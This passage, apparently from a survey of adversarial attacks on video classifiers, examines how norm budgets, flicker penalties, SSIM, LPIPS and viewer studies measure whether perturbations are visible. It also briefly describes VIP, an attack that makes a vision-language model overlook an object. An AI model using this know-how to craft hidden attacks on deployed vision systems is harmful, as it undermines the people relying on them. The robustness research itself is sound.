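$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2{,}408{,}448}} \approx 0.00064$$

or about 0.16 grey levels, which an 8-bit file can't even store. A radius of 1 on a 64-frame clip at the same resolution guarantees half as much. Changing the type of noise doesn't solve the problem, according to Joshi and colleagues, who cite a result that certificates for norms other than l2 become trivial when the input has very many values.

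A guarantee against changes of up to 8/255 in every value of the 16-frame clip would require an l2 radius of 48.7. Certifying this radius with 1,000 noisy copies requires noise with a standard deviation at least 21 times the range from black to white, and at that minimum the base classifier would have to label every copy correctly.

Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a small picture becomes a 4 by 4 block in a larger one, averaging over the block reduces the noise to a quarter. The larger picture can therefore withstand four times as much noise, and its l2 radius grows fast enough to keep the l-infinity guarantee the same. The argument should also work for repeated frames, since averaging 16 identical frames reduces the noise by the same factor. Joshi and colleagues didn't see this tolerance in their classifiers, which they suspect is because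 3D networks are difficult to train on noisy video.

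## Flicker: measuring how the change varies from frame to frame

A viewer sees the frames of a video in a fixed order, but none of the usual norms depends on that order. Suppose that a perturbation shifts every pixel in a frame by the same amount, so that one number describes each frame. The table compares three such perturbations of a four-frame video:

| Offsets | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | l2,1 | Mean squared first difference | Mean squared second difference |
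|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The first difference, δ_{t+1} − δ_t, is the change in the perturbation from one frame to the next. The second difference, δ_{t+1} − 2δ_t + δ_{t−1}, is the change in the first difference. Both are cyclic here, meaning that the first frame follows the last.

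All three perturbations have the same size under every norm. But the first makes the whole video slightly brighter, which a viewer without the original might never notice, while the last makes it flash.

### One colour offset per frame

Pony and colleagues designed their perturbations around these differences. In each frame, they add one offset to all the red values, one to all the green values and one to all the blue values. The offsets vary from frame to frame, but within a single frame they add no pattern and could pass for a change in the lighting. They solve the penalty form

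$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\big(\beta_1 D_1(\delta) + \beta_2 D_2(\delta)\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n(\delta)$$

with one penalty on the size of the offsets and another on their differences:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2 \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \Big(\|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}\|_2^2\Big)$$

Here δ_t is the list of three offsets for frame t. The first differences in D₂ penalise flicker in general, and the second differences penalise spikes and sudden reversals. Pony and colleagues give the two penalties equal weight unless they state otherwise.

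Cyclic differences suit a perturbation that repeats in a loop. In a clip that plays once, they also penalise the jump from the last frame back to the first, which viewers never see. A steady fade with offsets 0, 1, 2 and 3 has first differences of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the largest in magnitude, −3, comes from that jump.

To describe their results, Pony and colleagues use absolute values instead of squares. *Thickness* is the mean of |δ_t| over frames and colours, and *roughness* is the mean of |δ_{t+1} − δ_t|, both as percentages of the pixel range. Roughness can be at most twice the thickness, which happens when the offsets alternate between two opposite values. The results for the classifier I3D on Kinetics-400 were:

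| Perturbation | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| Shared by one class | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Universal | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Universal, unknown start time | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The last perturbation is thicker than the ordinary universal one but smoother. This may be because shifting a perturbation by one frame changes it by its first difference, so a smooth perturbation loses less of its effect when it is misaligned with the clip.

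Pony and colleagues also tested whether the order of the offsets matters to the model. They took the universal perturbation for I3D at several l-infinity limits and shuffled its values across frames and colours. The shuffled version has the same l1, l2 and l-infinity norms as the original. They also tried two kinds of random flicker within the same range of values:

| Limit, per cent of range | Optimised | Shuffled | Random, extreme values only | Random, uniform |
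|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% | 14.2% |
| 15 | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% | 20.3% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 32.1% |

Shuffling cut the fooling rate by more than half at every limit, so I3D responds to the arrangement of the offsets as well as their size. Some of the drop may come from mixing up the colours, since the shuffle did not keep each frame's three offsets together. The 93.0 per cent is less striking when compared with the random results. At a limit of 20 per cent, which allows shifts of 51 grey levels, even random flicker misled the classifier on a third to a half of the videos.

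### A larger change that was harder to notice

Reducing thickness and reducing roughness are conflicting aims. To show this, Pony and colleagues computed two perturbations for a clip of someone juggling, both of which misled I3D. One search penalised only thickness and the other only roughness:

| Penalty | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness only | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Roughness only | 7.45% | 2.20% |

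They report that the second perturbation was less noticeable than the first, although its average offset was about 19 grey levels and the first's was under 8. If they are right, l1 ranks the two in the wrong order, because it is 2.5 times larger for the less noticeable one.

This is the researchers' observation of one video, not the result of a viewer study. They chose a difficult clip that needed large offsets so that the difference would be easy to see in an illustration. In a second example, switching from a thickness penalty to a roughness penalty raised thickness from 0.87 to 1.66 per cent and cut roughness from 1.24 to 0.60 per cent, but they don't compare how visible the two perturbations were.

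### Human sensitivity to flicker

Vision research gives some independent support for their observation. A common measure of flicker is the critical flicker frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. It normally describes a light that switches fully on and off, whereas adversarial flicker usually has low contrast. For low-contrast flicker, researchers measure the threshold, or smallest visible contrast, at each frequency, where contrast is the amplitude of the brightness change divided by the average brightness. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold.

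Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues (2025), in *elaTCSF*, measured 16 people's sensitivity to flicker using a television that flickered slightly as its refresh rate switched back and forth. In the main stage, participants saw a steady display and a flickering one in random order and had to identify the flickering one. The threshold was the contrast at which they would be right 75 per cent of the time. Sensitivity peaked at around 8 cycles per second (Hz), and larger flickering areas were easier to detect. Above 8 Hz, sensitivity fell quickly for small areas but much less for large ones.

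Their model extends an industry-standard formula for sensitivity at frequency f:

$$S(f) = 148.7\,\Big|\,(1+2\pi i f\tau)^{-15} - 0.882\,(1+2\pi i f\kappa\tau)^{-16}\Big|$$

with τ = 0.00267 seconds and κ = 1.834. The first term is a fast response to light, and the second is a slightly weaker, slower response that the formula subtracts. For slow changes the two terms nearly cancel, so sensitivity is low. For very fast changes both terms are small, so sensitivity is low again.

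We can compare this curve with Pony and colleagues' penalties. If the offsets follow a sine wave with frequency f in a video with F frames per second, the first differences have an amplitude s = 2 sin(πf/F) times that of the offsets, and the second differences s² times. With equal weights, the total penalty for waves of the same amplitude is therefore proportional to 1 + s² + s⁴. The penalty depends on squared amplitudes, so the fair comparison is with squared sensitivity. For a video with 25 frames per second, the values are:

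| Frequency | Smallest visible contrast | Squared sensitivity, relative to 1 Hz | Penalty, relative to 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 2.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 Hz | 0.8% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 8 Hz | 0.6% | 21 | 11 |
| 12.5 Hz | 0.7% | 15 | 20 |

The penalty roughly follows human sensitivity to flicker. It is too lenient at 4 and 8 Hz and too strict at 12.5 Hz, where sensitivity has begun to fall but the penalty is still rising. A search that uses this penalty may therefore leave too much flicker in the range where people see it best.

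Flicker in this video can't be faster than 12.5 Hz, because a full cycle takes at least two frames. None of it is therefore too fast to see. At 60 frames per second, a pattern that alternates every frame would flicker at 30 Hz, where the threshold is about 3.7 per cent. Roughness doesn't depend on the frame rate, so it would be the same for this pattern at either rate.

The ratio of roughness to thickness is about s for a sine wave, so we can use it to estimate a frequency for each of the two juggling perturbations. At 25 frames per second, the thinner perturbation behaves like flicker at 7.6 Hz and the smoother one like flicker at 1.2 Hz. The visibility thresholds, or smallest visible contrasts, at those frequencies are about 0.59 and 2.3 per cent. The thinner perturbation's thickness is 5.1 times its threshold and the smoother one's is 3.2 times, so the formula also predicts that the smoother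 one is harder to see. This check is only approximate, because real perturbations mix many frequencies and a constant offset would add to the thickness without causing flicker.

Small budgets can also allow visible uniform flicker, at least on a plain, still background. On a typical screen, brightness rises roughly as the pixel value to the power of 2.2, so shifting a medium grey area by one level changes its brightness by about 1.7 per cent. At 8 Hz, that is about three times the threshold for seeing flicker, and a budget of 8/255 allows a shift eight times as large.

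The thresholds will differ in ordinary viewing. The standard formula leaves out the brightness of the screen, the area of the flicker and its position in the visual field, which is why Cai and colleagues extended it. They took their measurements on dim displays, and in brighter conditions peak sensitivity moves to higher frequencies. The formula also covers only changes in brightness, while Pony and colleagues' offsets can change the hue too. Movement in the scene may hide some flicker.

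Roughness also doesn't account for the size of the area that changes together, which affects how visible the flicker is. Suppose the perturbation at every pixel alternates between +1 and −1. If all the pixels start at +1, the whole frame flashes. If half start at +1 and half at −1, in a fine mixture, the average brightness of each small region stays nearly constant. The mean frame-to-frame change is 2 in both cases. Pony and colleagues' offsets always shift the whole frame together, so they may be among the most visible perturbations for a given roughness.

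### Is a change to a few frames easier or harder to see?

Wei and colleagues showed that changing a few frames could be enough to mislead a classifier. They argued that perturbations should affect as few frames as possible, partly to make them less perceptible. Pony and colleagues argue that such sparsity is undesirable because it looks unnatural to viewers and helps detectors that examine single images, whereas uniform colour shifts occur in ordinary videos when the lighting changes.

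The l2,1 norm measures the offset in each frame independently of the neighbouring frames. In Pony and colleagues' penalties, an isolated offset of 1 adds 1 to the sum for size, 2 to the sum for first differences and 6 to the sum for second differences. An offset of 1 in every frame adds 1 per frame to the sum for size and nothing to the other two. If the three sums are weighted equally, changing one frame of a nine-frame clip therefore adds the same total penalty as changing all nine by the same amount.

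Viewer tests have produced some evidence for both sides. Hwang and colleagues found that viewers could easily detect Pony and colleagues' flicker, while a change to one frame, which lasts 33 to 40 milliseconds at normal speed, was inconspicuous in a moving video. They also cite earlier work in which people noticed distortions that change over time more readily than spatial ones. But *LocalStyleFool* describes a user survey in which conspicuous patches on a few frames greatly reduced the ratings for consistency, which covers smoothness both within a frame and between frames.

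Neither result isolates the effect of the number of frames. Hwang and colleagues' one-frame change was a fine pattern with a separate value for each pixel, whereas the flicker shifted whole frames uniformly. Larger flickering areas are easier to see. The patches in the other survey might have been obvious in any number of frames. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that their universal pattern was visible when they reproduced it with a coloured lamp.

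To test Wei and colleagues' claim, an experiment could vary the number of altered frames while keeping the spatial pattern and fooling rate the same. For each video, researchers could compute the weakest successful perturbation that changes 1, 4, 8 or all of the frames. Viewers would then watch the original and altered clips at normal speed, in random order, and say which was altered. If the claim is right, viewers should be correct less often when fewer frames change.

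The experiment would need perturbations with and without a smoothness penalty, because a comparison with rough perturbations alone would not test Pony and colleagues' claim. It should also use several models, because they may differ in how strong a change they require. I3D gives some frames much more weight than others, so a weak change to a heavily weighted frame may be enough to alter its prediction, while a model that weights frames more evenly may require a stronger and more visible change.

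### Allowing for movement in the scene

Roughness compares the perturbation in neighbouring frames, so calculating it requires the original video. The mean absolute difference between consecutive frames is the simplest measure of flicker that needs only the modified video. *PPEDCRF* (2026), which proposes a way to hide a video's location by altering the background, uses this as a flicker score. The method scored 4.80, compared with 5.97 for a random mask and 9.06 for Gaussian noise over the whole frame. The score was also 4.80 without the method's temporal component, so that component did not reduce flicker by this measure.

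A moving object also changes pixel values from frame to frame, so an action video can score high even if nothing flickers. A motion-compensated measure is designed to remove this effect. It uses *optical flow*, an estimate of how far each point has moved between two frames, to align one frame with the other. It then compares the aligned frames, leaving out areas visible in only one.

Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureFool*, use a measure of this kind called the temporal inconsistency index:

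$$\text{TI} = \frac{1}{2(T-1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big[E(x_t, x_1) + E(x_t, x_{t-1})\Big]$$

where E is the mean absolute difference that remains after alignment. Comparing each frame with the previous one picks up rapid flicker, and comparing it with the first frame picks up gradual drift. On a still four-frame video, a constant offset of +1 gives an index of 0, and offsets of +1, −1, +1 and −1 give 1.67.

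Tang and colleagues compared five attacks on two classifiers, using 100 videos from each of three collections. The ranges below cover all six combinations:

| Attack | What it adds | Temporal inconsistency index |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureFool | One pattern, repeated in every frame | 3.17–4.35 |
| BSC | Transparent on-screen comments | 3.97–4.94 |
| Adv-watermark | A translucent watermark | 4.62–5.26 |
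| Sparse-RS | Patches from a random search | 5.68–8.31 |
| PatchAttack | Coloured patches | 65.3–158.0 |

FeatureFool had the lowest index in every combination. Its perturbation is the same in every frame, so its roughness is zero apart from the effects of clipping, but its index is above zero. One reason is that the pattern stays still while the scene moves, so aligning the scene across frames misaligns the pattern. Errors in the optical flow and natural changes in lighting can also give even a clean video an index above zero.

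Tang and colleagues don't report the index for clean videos, but they do report it at different strengths. For the classifier C3D on UCF-101, the index was 2.42 at a quarter of the usual strength, 3.17 at the usual strength and 10.04 at two and a half times that. The small difference between the first two suggests that much of the 3.17 comes from the original videos.

The values for PatchAttack are hard to explain. If the index is in grey levels, two unrelated frames of uniformly random pixels would differ by only 85 on average. An index of 158 would mean that most of the picture swings between dark and bright, which patches on part of the frame should not cause. The figures may use a different scale or contain an error. *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024), an earlier paper by Tang, Xiao and others, also reports poor temporal consistency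 for PatchAttack and suggests that its solid-colour patches are the cause, so the low ranking is more credible than the size of the gap.

Other studies use different scales. For example, *ReToMe-VA* (2024) scores motion smoothness and temporal flickering separately, and higher values are better, so its results cannot be compared directly with the index.

A video with a low flicker score doesn't always look good. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018), which presents a way to remove flicker from processed videos, points out that an extremely blurred video can be very stable over time. In a study, 60 people compared this method with an older one. The two had similar motion-compensated errors, averaging 0.030 and 0.032 on one set of videos, but the new method's output stayed closer to the processed video it started from. Viewers preferred the new method 62 per cent of the time, mainly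 because it preserved the intended effect, while those who chose the older method did so because it flickered less.

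## From numerical distance to what people can see

Most research on adversarial videos treats the size of a perturbation as a guide to how visible it is. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, cite several studies that undermine this assumption. According to those studies, closeness in a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

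### Where norms and viewers disagree

Shifting a frame by one pixel can produce a numerically large change that people rarely notice. Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 frame is black and the right half is white. Moving the boundary one pixel to the left turns a column of 224 pixels white, which changes 672 values by the full range. This perturbation has an l-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, and an l2 size of 25.9. Changing every value in the frame by 8 grey levels gives an l2 size of only 12.2. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same point about slight rotations, which produce large norms but are hard for people to see.

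In a video, a short delay has a similar effect. If the boundary moves one pixel per frame, showing the clip one frame late changes a whole column of pixels in every frame. At 30 frames per second, the delay is a thirtieth of a second, and each frame looks as natural as before.

A perturbation with a small norm can also be noticeable. Borji notes that a faint perturbation is easier to see on a sketch than on a photograph, because a sketch has no background texture to hide it. Erasing a few important edges can also change what a picture appears to show while adding little to the norm. The lp norms weight all pixels equally, although some, such as those on edges, matter more to people.

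### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small windows of two images instead of separate pixels. For a window x in the original and the matching window y in the altered image, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

where μ is the mean of a window, σ² is its variance and σ_xy is the covariance of the two windows. The first fraction compares their brightness. The second compares their contrast and structure, and is close to 1 if light and dark areas fall in the same places and differ by similar amounts. The constants C₁ and C₂ stop the fractions from becoming unstable in dark or flat windows, and are usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The SSIM of a whole image is the average over its windows. It is 1 for identical images and can be as low as −1.

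The table applies the formula to three perturbations of a window with a mean brightness of 100. Each one changes every value by 8 grey levels, so all three have the same size under every norm:

| Change | Original window | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| +8 everywhere | Flat or textured | 0.997 |
| A random mixture of +8 and −8 | Textured, with a standard deviation of 40 | 0.981 |
| A random mixture of +8 and −8 | Flat | 0.478 |

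SSIM gives the lowest score to noise on a flat area, where there is no texture to mask it. To use SSIM as a constraint in place of the norm, we can require every frame to stay above a threshold s:

$$\text{SSIM}(x_t, x'_t) \ge s \quad \text{for every frame } t$$

SSIM still compares windows at the same position in both images, so it only partly solves the problem of shifts. If a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. The SSIM is then almost −1, although a viewer sees the same stripes.

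### Eighteen viewers and 360 altered images

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) tested on still images whether such measures follow human judgement better than norms do. The researchers altered each of 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths, which gave 360 images. The strengths ranged from changes nobody could see to severe damage.

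Eighteen people rated the results in a room with controlled lighting, sitting at a distance of seven times the picture's height. The original was always on the left and the altered version on the right, and the viewers knew this. They rated each altered image from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with three norms and fifteen established measures of image fidelity. The table gives some of the results:

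| Measure | Rank correlation with viewers | Linear correlation after fitting a curve |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| l2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| l0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| UQI (universal quality index) | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| l-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that lp norms are unsuitable for measuring visible changes and that the fidelity measures are a solid alternative. Their results support this for l-infinity, which did worst by a wide margin, probably because the attacks distribute their changes differently. A large change to a few pixels and the same change to every pixel have equal l-infinity norms, but the second is much easier to see.

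For l2, the conclusion is too broad. Only MAD had a higher rank correlation, and PSNR had the same one. The tie between l2 and PSNR is no coincidence, because PSNR is the l2 norm on a logarithmic scale. For an image with n values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -20\log_{10}\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

All the images had the same number of values, so PSNR and l2 must rank them in opposite orders. The linear correlations differ only because the fitted curve suited the logarithmic scale better. On that scale, the l2 norm came second of all the measures in both columns.

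The study has two limitations as a test of budgets. First, all six attacks add a pattern to the pixel values, so the images included no shifts or rotations, for which norms work worst. Second, a measure that ranks images well from "imperceptible" to "very annoying" can still be unreliable near the point where a change first becomes visible, which is where a budget for invisible changes must be set.

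### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares images through the internal values of an image classifier. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it as follows:

1. Pass both images through the same network and record the values that each layer computes. A layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each.
2. Scale each list to an l2 size of 1, so that only its pattern matters and not its strength.
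3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list φ(x) for each image, and take the l2 distance between the two lists.

For a video, a limit on every frame is

$$\|\phi(x_t) - \phi(x'_t)\|_2 \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every frame } t$$

This is still an l2 limit, but it applies to the network's features instead of the pixels. The original LPIPS also weights the features to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because earlier work had found that LPIPS follows human vision well without them.

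They tested it with online participants. Each participant saw an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for one second, and said whether the two images were the same or different. The altered images came from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Two used l2 and l-infinity perturbations, one moved pixels slightly, one changed colours, one altered the image in the frequency form that JPEG files use, and two searched within an LPIPS limit. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They called only 4.1 per cent of identical pairs "different", so few were guessing.

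When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier, its average distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. The correlation was lower for l2 than for LPIPS, even with an untrained LPIPS network. These correlations use averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS may be less accurate for a single image.

The poorer result for l2 here could be consistent with Fezza and colleagues' finding, because their attacks all added patterns to pixel values, and l2 may rank such patterns well. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested attacks that moved pixels or changed colours. They found that lp norms gave very different distances to different types of attack, while LPIPS gave similar distances to changes that were about equally visible. An l2 budget may therefore be a fair way to compare two noise-like perturbations but a poor way to compare noise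 with a slight shift.

### Searching within an LPIPS limit

Replacing a norm with LPIPS makes the search harder. Under an l2 budget, the best small step is proportional to the gradient g. Under an LPIPS limit, it also depends on how strongly the features respond to each pixel. Let J be the matrix of those responses. For a step of LPIPS size η, Laidlaw and colleagues derive

$$\delta = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top (J^\top J)^{-1} g}}$$

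If the features were the pixels themselves, J would be the identity matrix and this would be the ordinary l2 step. Otherwise, the formula favours changes that raise the loss but barely affect the features. Inverting JᵀJ takes too much computation, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step. They also approximate the projection, because the set of images within an LPIPS limit has an irregular shape.

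Their stronger attack uses a penalty that applies only outside the limit, and leaves the projection to the end:

$$\max_{x'}\ A(x') - \lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

where A is a margin loss that is high when the classifier is wrong. Unlike the penalty form with a norm, this objective doesn't reward making the perturbation smaller once it is within the limit.

They then compared classifiers that had trained on different kinds of perturbation. All the classifiers were ResNet-50 networks for still images in 100 categories. The strengths of the attacks in the l-infinity, l2 and moved-pixel columns were about equally visible in the study with participants:

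| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Moved pixels | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On l-infinity perturbations | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| On l2 perturbations | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 0.5% |
| On LPIPS-limited perturbations | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 2.4% |

The classifier trained against l-infinity attacks was right on 55.7 per cent of images under that attack, but on only 4.6 per cent under an equally visible attack that moved the pixels. Accuracy under one norm can therefore be a poor guide to robustness against other changes that look just as small. LPIPS training protected better across the different attack types, but no training method protected much against the strongest LPIPS attack.

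### The just noticeable difference

SSIM and LPIPS are numerical measures, and a researcher still has to decide where to set the limit. The just noticeable difference (JND) refers directly to viewers. It is the smallest change that they detect at a chosen rate, such as 75 per cent of the time in a test with two options. As a constraint, it is

$$D(X, X') \le \text{JND}(X)$$

where D measures the distortion and the threshold depends on the video. A simpler version gives each value its own limit, |δᵢ| ≤ Jᵢ(X), which might be 2 grey levels in a clear sky and 12 in gravel. That is a weighted l-infinity limit, so a search can still enforce it by clipping each change. It assumes, however, that the visibility of a change at one pixel doesn't depend on changes elsewhere, and uniform flicker violates this assumption.

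Salamati and colleagues ask people to judge similarity during the search instead of using a formula. Their algorithm generates at most 20 altered images at a time, a participant picks those that look most like the original, and the algorithm generates new candidates near them. It uses only these choices, not scores or gradients, and it found misclassified images after about ten rounds. It also misled networks trained to resist l-infinity perturbations. The images came from collections of handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The same method would take longer with video, because ten rounds of 20 five-second clips would require almost 17 minutes of viewing for each adversarial video.

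Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in Video Quality Assessment Models*, start from the JND constraint but replace it with norms. They studied models that predict how highly viewers would rate a video's quality without access to an undistorted version. The output is a score instead of a label, so they use the objective

$$\min_{X'}\ |f(X') - b| \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(X, X') \le \text{JND}$$

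where f is the model's score and b is the wrong end of the scale, 0 for a good video and 1 for a poor one. They explain that the JND depends on brightness, contrast and the individual viewer, and that experiments with viewers take a lot of time and labour. They therefore use strict limits on the l-infinity norm and on the root-mean-square change, which is the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values.

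In white-box tests, the root-mean-square limit was 1/255. (The paper gives the l-infinity limit as 1/255 in one place and 3/255 in another.) Four models were tested on 50 videos from each of five collections. On KoNViD-1k, the rank correlation between viewers' ratings and model scores fell from 0.79 to −0.72 for VSFA and from 0.84 to −0.74 for BVQA-2022, so both models tended to give the lowest scores to the videos that viewers rated highest. Altering a tenth of the frames lowered VSFA's correlation to −0.27.

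These results show that the models are very sensitive to small changes. The claim that viewers can't see the changes is less well supported, because it relies on the strict limits and on example frames. A limit of one grey level on the root-mean-square change still allows a change of 10 levels in 1 per cent of the values.

### One altered frame under an SSIM limit

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, used SSIM for video because they wanted to move pixels as well as change their values. A camera that shakes slightly moves every edge in the picture, which gives a large norm but looks natural. Their method, DeepSAVA, minimises the penalty form

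$$\lambda\sum_t\big(1-\text{SSIM}(x_t,x'_t)\big) - \ell(X', y)$$

over added noise, small displacements of the pixels and the choice of which frame to alter. The choice of frame has no gradient, so DeepSAVA tries several frames and uses the results so far to decide which to try next. This took about 16 seconds per video, compared with 70 seconds for trying every frame, and the fooling rates were the same.

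In the main experiment, DeepSAVA altered one frame in each 40-frame clip and misled the classifier I3D on 99.89 per cent of UCF101 videos and 99.92 per cent of HMDB51 videos. However, this experiment used SSIM only as a penalty, not as a limit, and the search stopped after at most 100 steps. Each step changed a pixel value by roughly 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so 100 steps could in principle change it from black to white.

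Mu and colleagues also ran searches with fixed limits on SSIM or on the l2,1 norm. These are the fooling rates for I3D on UCF101 with one altered frame:

| Limit | Wei and colleagues' method | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM at least 0.98 | 8.06% | 16.56% | 35.44% |
| SSIM at least 0.96 | 10.1% | 51.9% | 96.20% |
| l2,1 at most 0.08 | 40.51% | 48.1% | 88.61% |
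| l2,1 at most 0.09 | 41.77% | 54.43% | 93.67% |

DeepSAVA's fooling rate depends heavily on the SSIM limit. At the stricter limit of 0.98, it was about a third of the headline figure, and loosening the limit to 0.96 raised it by 61 percentage points. Mu and colleagues justify thresholds above 0.95 by citing Fezza and colleagues, but that study compared SSIM with viewers' ratings and didn't propose a threshold for visibility.

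The choice of measure also affects how methods compare. At an SSIM of 0.96, DeepSAVA's fooling rate on the first frame was five times that of Wei and colleagues' method, but under either l2,1 limit it was at most 1.3 times as high. Each method does relatively better under the measure it was built around. Comparing them under SSIM alone would exaggerate the advantage of moving pixels if SSIM penalises such changes too little, and comparing them under l2,1 alone would hide the advantage if that norm penalises them too much.

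Much of DeepSAVA's success comes from the choice of frame rather than from SSIM. Without a fixed limit, adding noise to the first frame misled I3D on 10.12 per cent of videos, moving its pixels did so on 29.99 per cent, and doing both did so on 47.57 per cent. Choosing which frame to perturb raised the combined attack's rate to 99.89 per cent. That fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that I3D gives some frames far more weight than others.

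An SSIM limit on a clip also needs a rule for combining frames. Mu and colleagues sum the loss 1 − SSIM over the frames, so unaltered frames contribute nothing. If the threshold of 0.96 applies to this sum, the one altered frame in a 40-frame clip must have an SSIM of at least 0.96. If it applied to the average over all 40 frames, that frame's SSIM could fall to −0.6, because (39 − 0.6)/40 is 0.96. A reported average SSIM of 0.96 for such a clip would therefore mean a very different perturbation.

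### Attacks without a norm limit

Some researchers set no norm limit and rely on other parts of the method to keep the change small. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) alter photographs so that a vision-language model overlooks a chosen object, such as something private, but still describes the rest of the picture. They do this by minimising the attention that early layers of the model's visual encoder give to the part of the image containing the object. Their main experiments have no norm limit because they prioritise the success of the attack and minimal visual disruption.

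The algorithm starts from a zero perturbation and takes N steps that each change a value by at most α, so it still implies a limit of Nα on the total change to any value. This limit can be very loose when N is large, but reporting it would let readers compare the result with attacks under an explicit budget.

*ReToMe-VA*, an example from video, also has no norm bound, and its scores for smoothness and flicker can't be converted into one. The fooling rate for such a method measures how often the attack works at the visual quality it happened to produce. To compare it with another method, a researcher would first need to match their visual quality, preferably as judged by viewers.

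### Misleading the similarity measures

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and adversarial perturbations can mislead neural networks. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether small perturbations could also change the output of similarity measures. They used sets of three images, a reference and two distorted versions, and kept the 12,227 sets in which every rater picked the same version as closer to the reference. They then perturbed the version a measure ranked closer until the measure ranked the other one closer.

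With PGD, no value could change by more than 0.03 on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 4 grey levels. Ghildyal and Liu judged by their own inspection that these changes were imperceptible. In another test, they altered only one pixel of each image. "Reversed" in the table is the share of initially correct rankings that an attack turned around, and the figures for accuracy after PGD follow from the counts in their results:

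| Measure | Correct before | Reversed by PGD | Correct after PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 79.7% | 24% | 60.5% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 37.5% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 20.4% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 10.5% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72.4% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than l2 did on unaltered images, but much less often after PGD. DISTS, another learned measure, uses a neural network to compare structure and texture. It was more accurate than l2 both before and after PGD, although one-pixel changes reversed two-thirds of its rankings.

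The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so a single pixel was a larger part of the picture than in a normal video frame.

The direction of these errors matters for adversarial videos. Ghildyal and Liu found changes that people don't see but that greatly increase the measured distance. A limit based on such a measure would exclude some invisible perturbations, so a search within it could miss attacks and make a model look more robust than it is. The opposite error, a low distance for an obvious change, would let visible perturbations through, but their experiment doesn't test for it. Laidlaw and colleagues included perturbations found by searching within LPIPS limits, and LPIPS still followed participants' answers across all seven attacks, which is some evidence against this second error.

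### Moving pictures

Fezza and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues, and Ghildyal and Liu all worked with still images. Averaging SSIM or LPIPS scores over the frames of a video ignores their order, as norms do. In the SSIM example, brightening a frame by 8 grey levels gives a score of 0.997, and so does darkening it by 8. A clip that is slightly brighter throughout therefore has the same average SSIM, to three decimal places, as one that alternates between brighter and darker from frame to frame.

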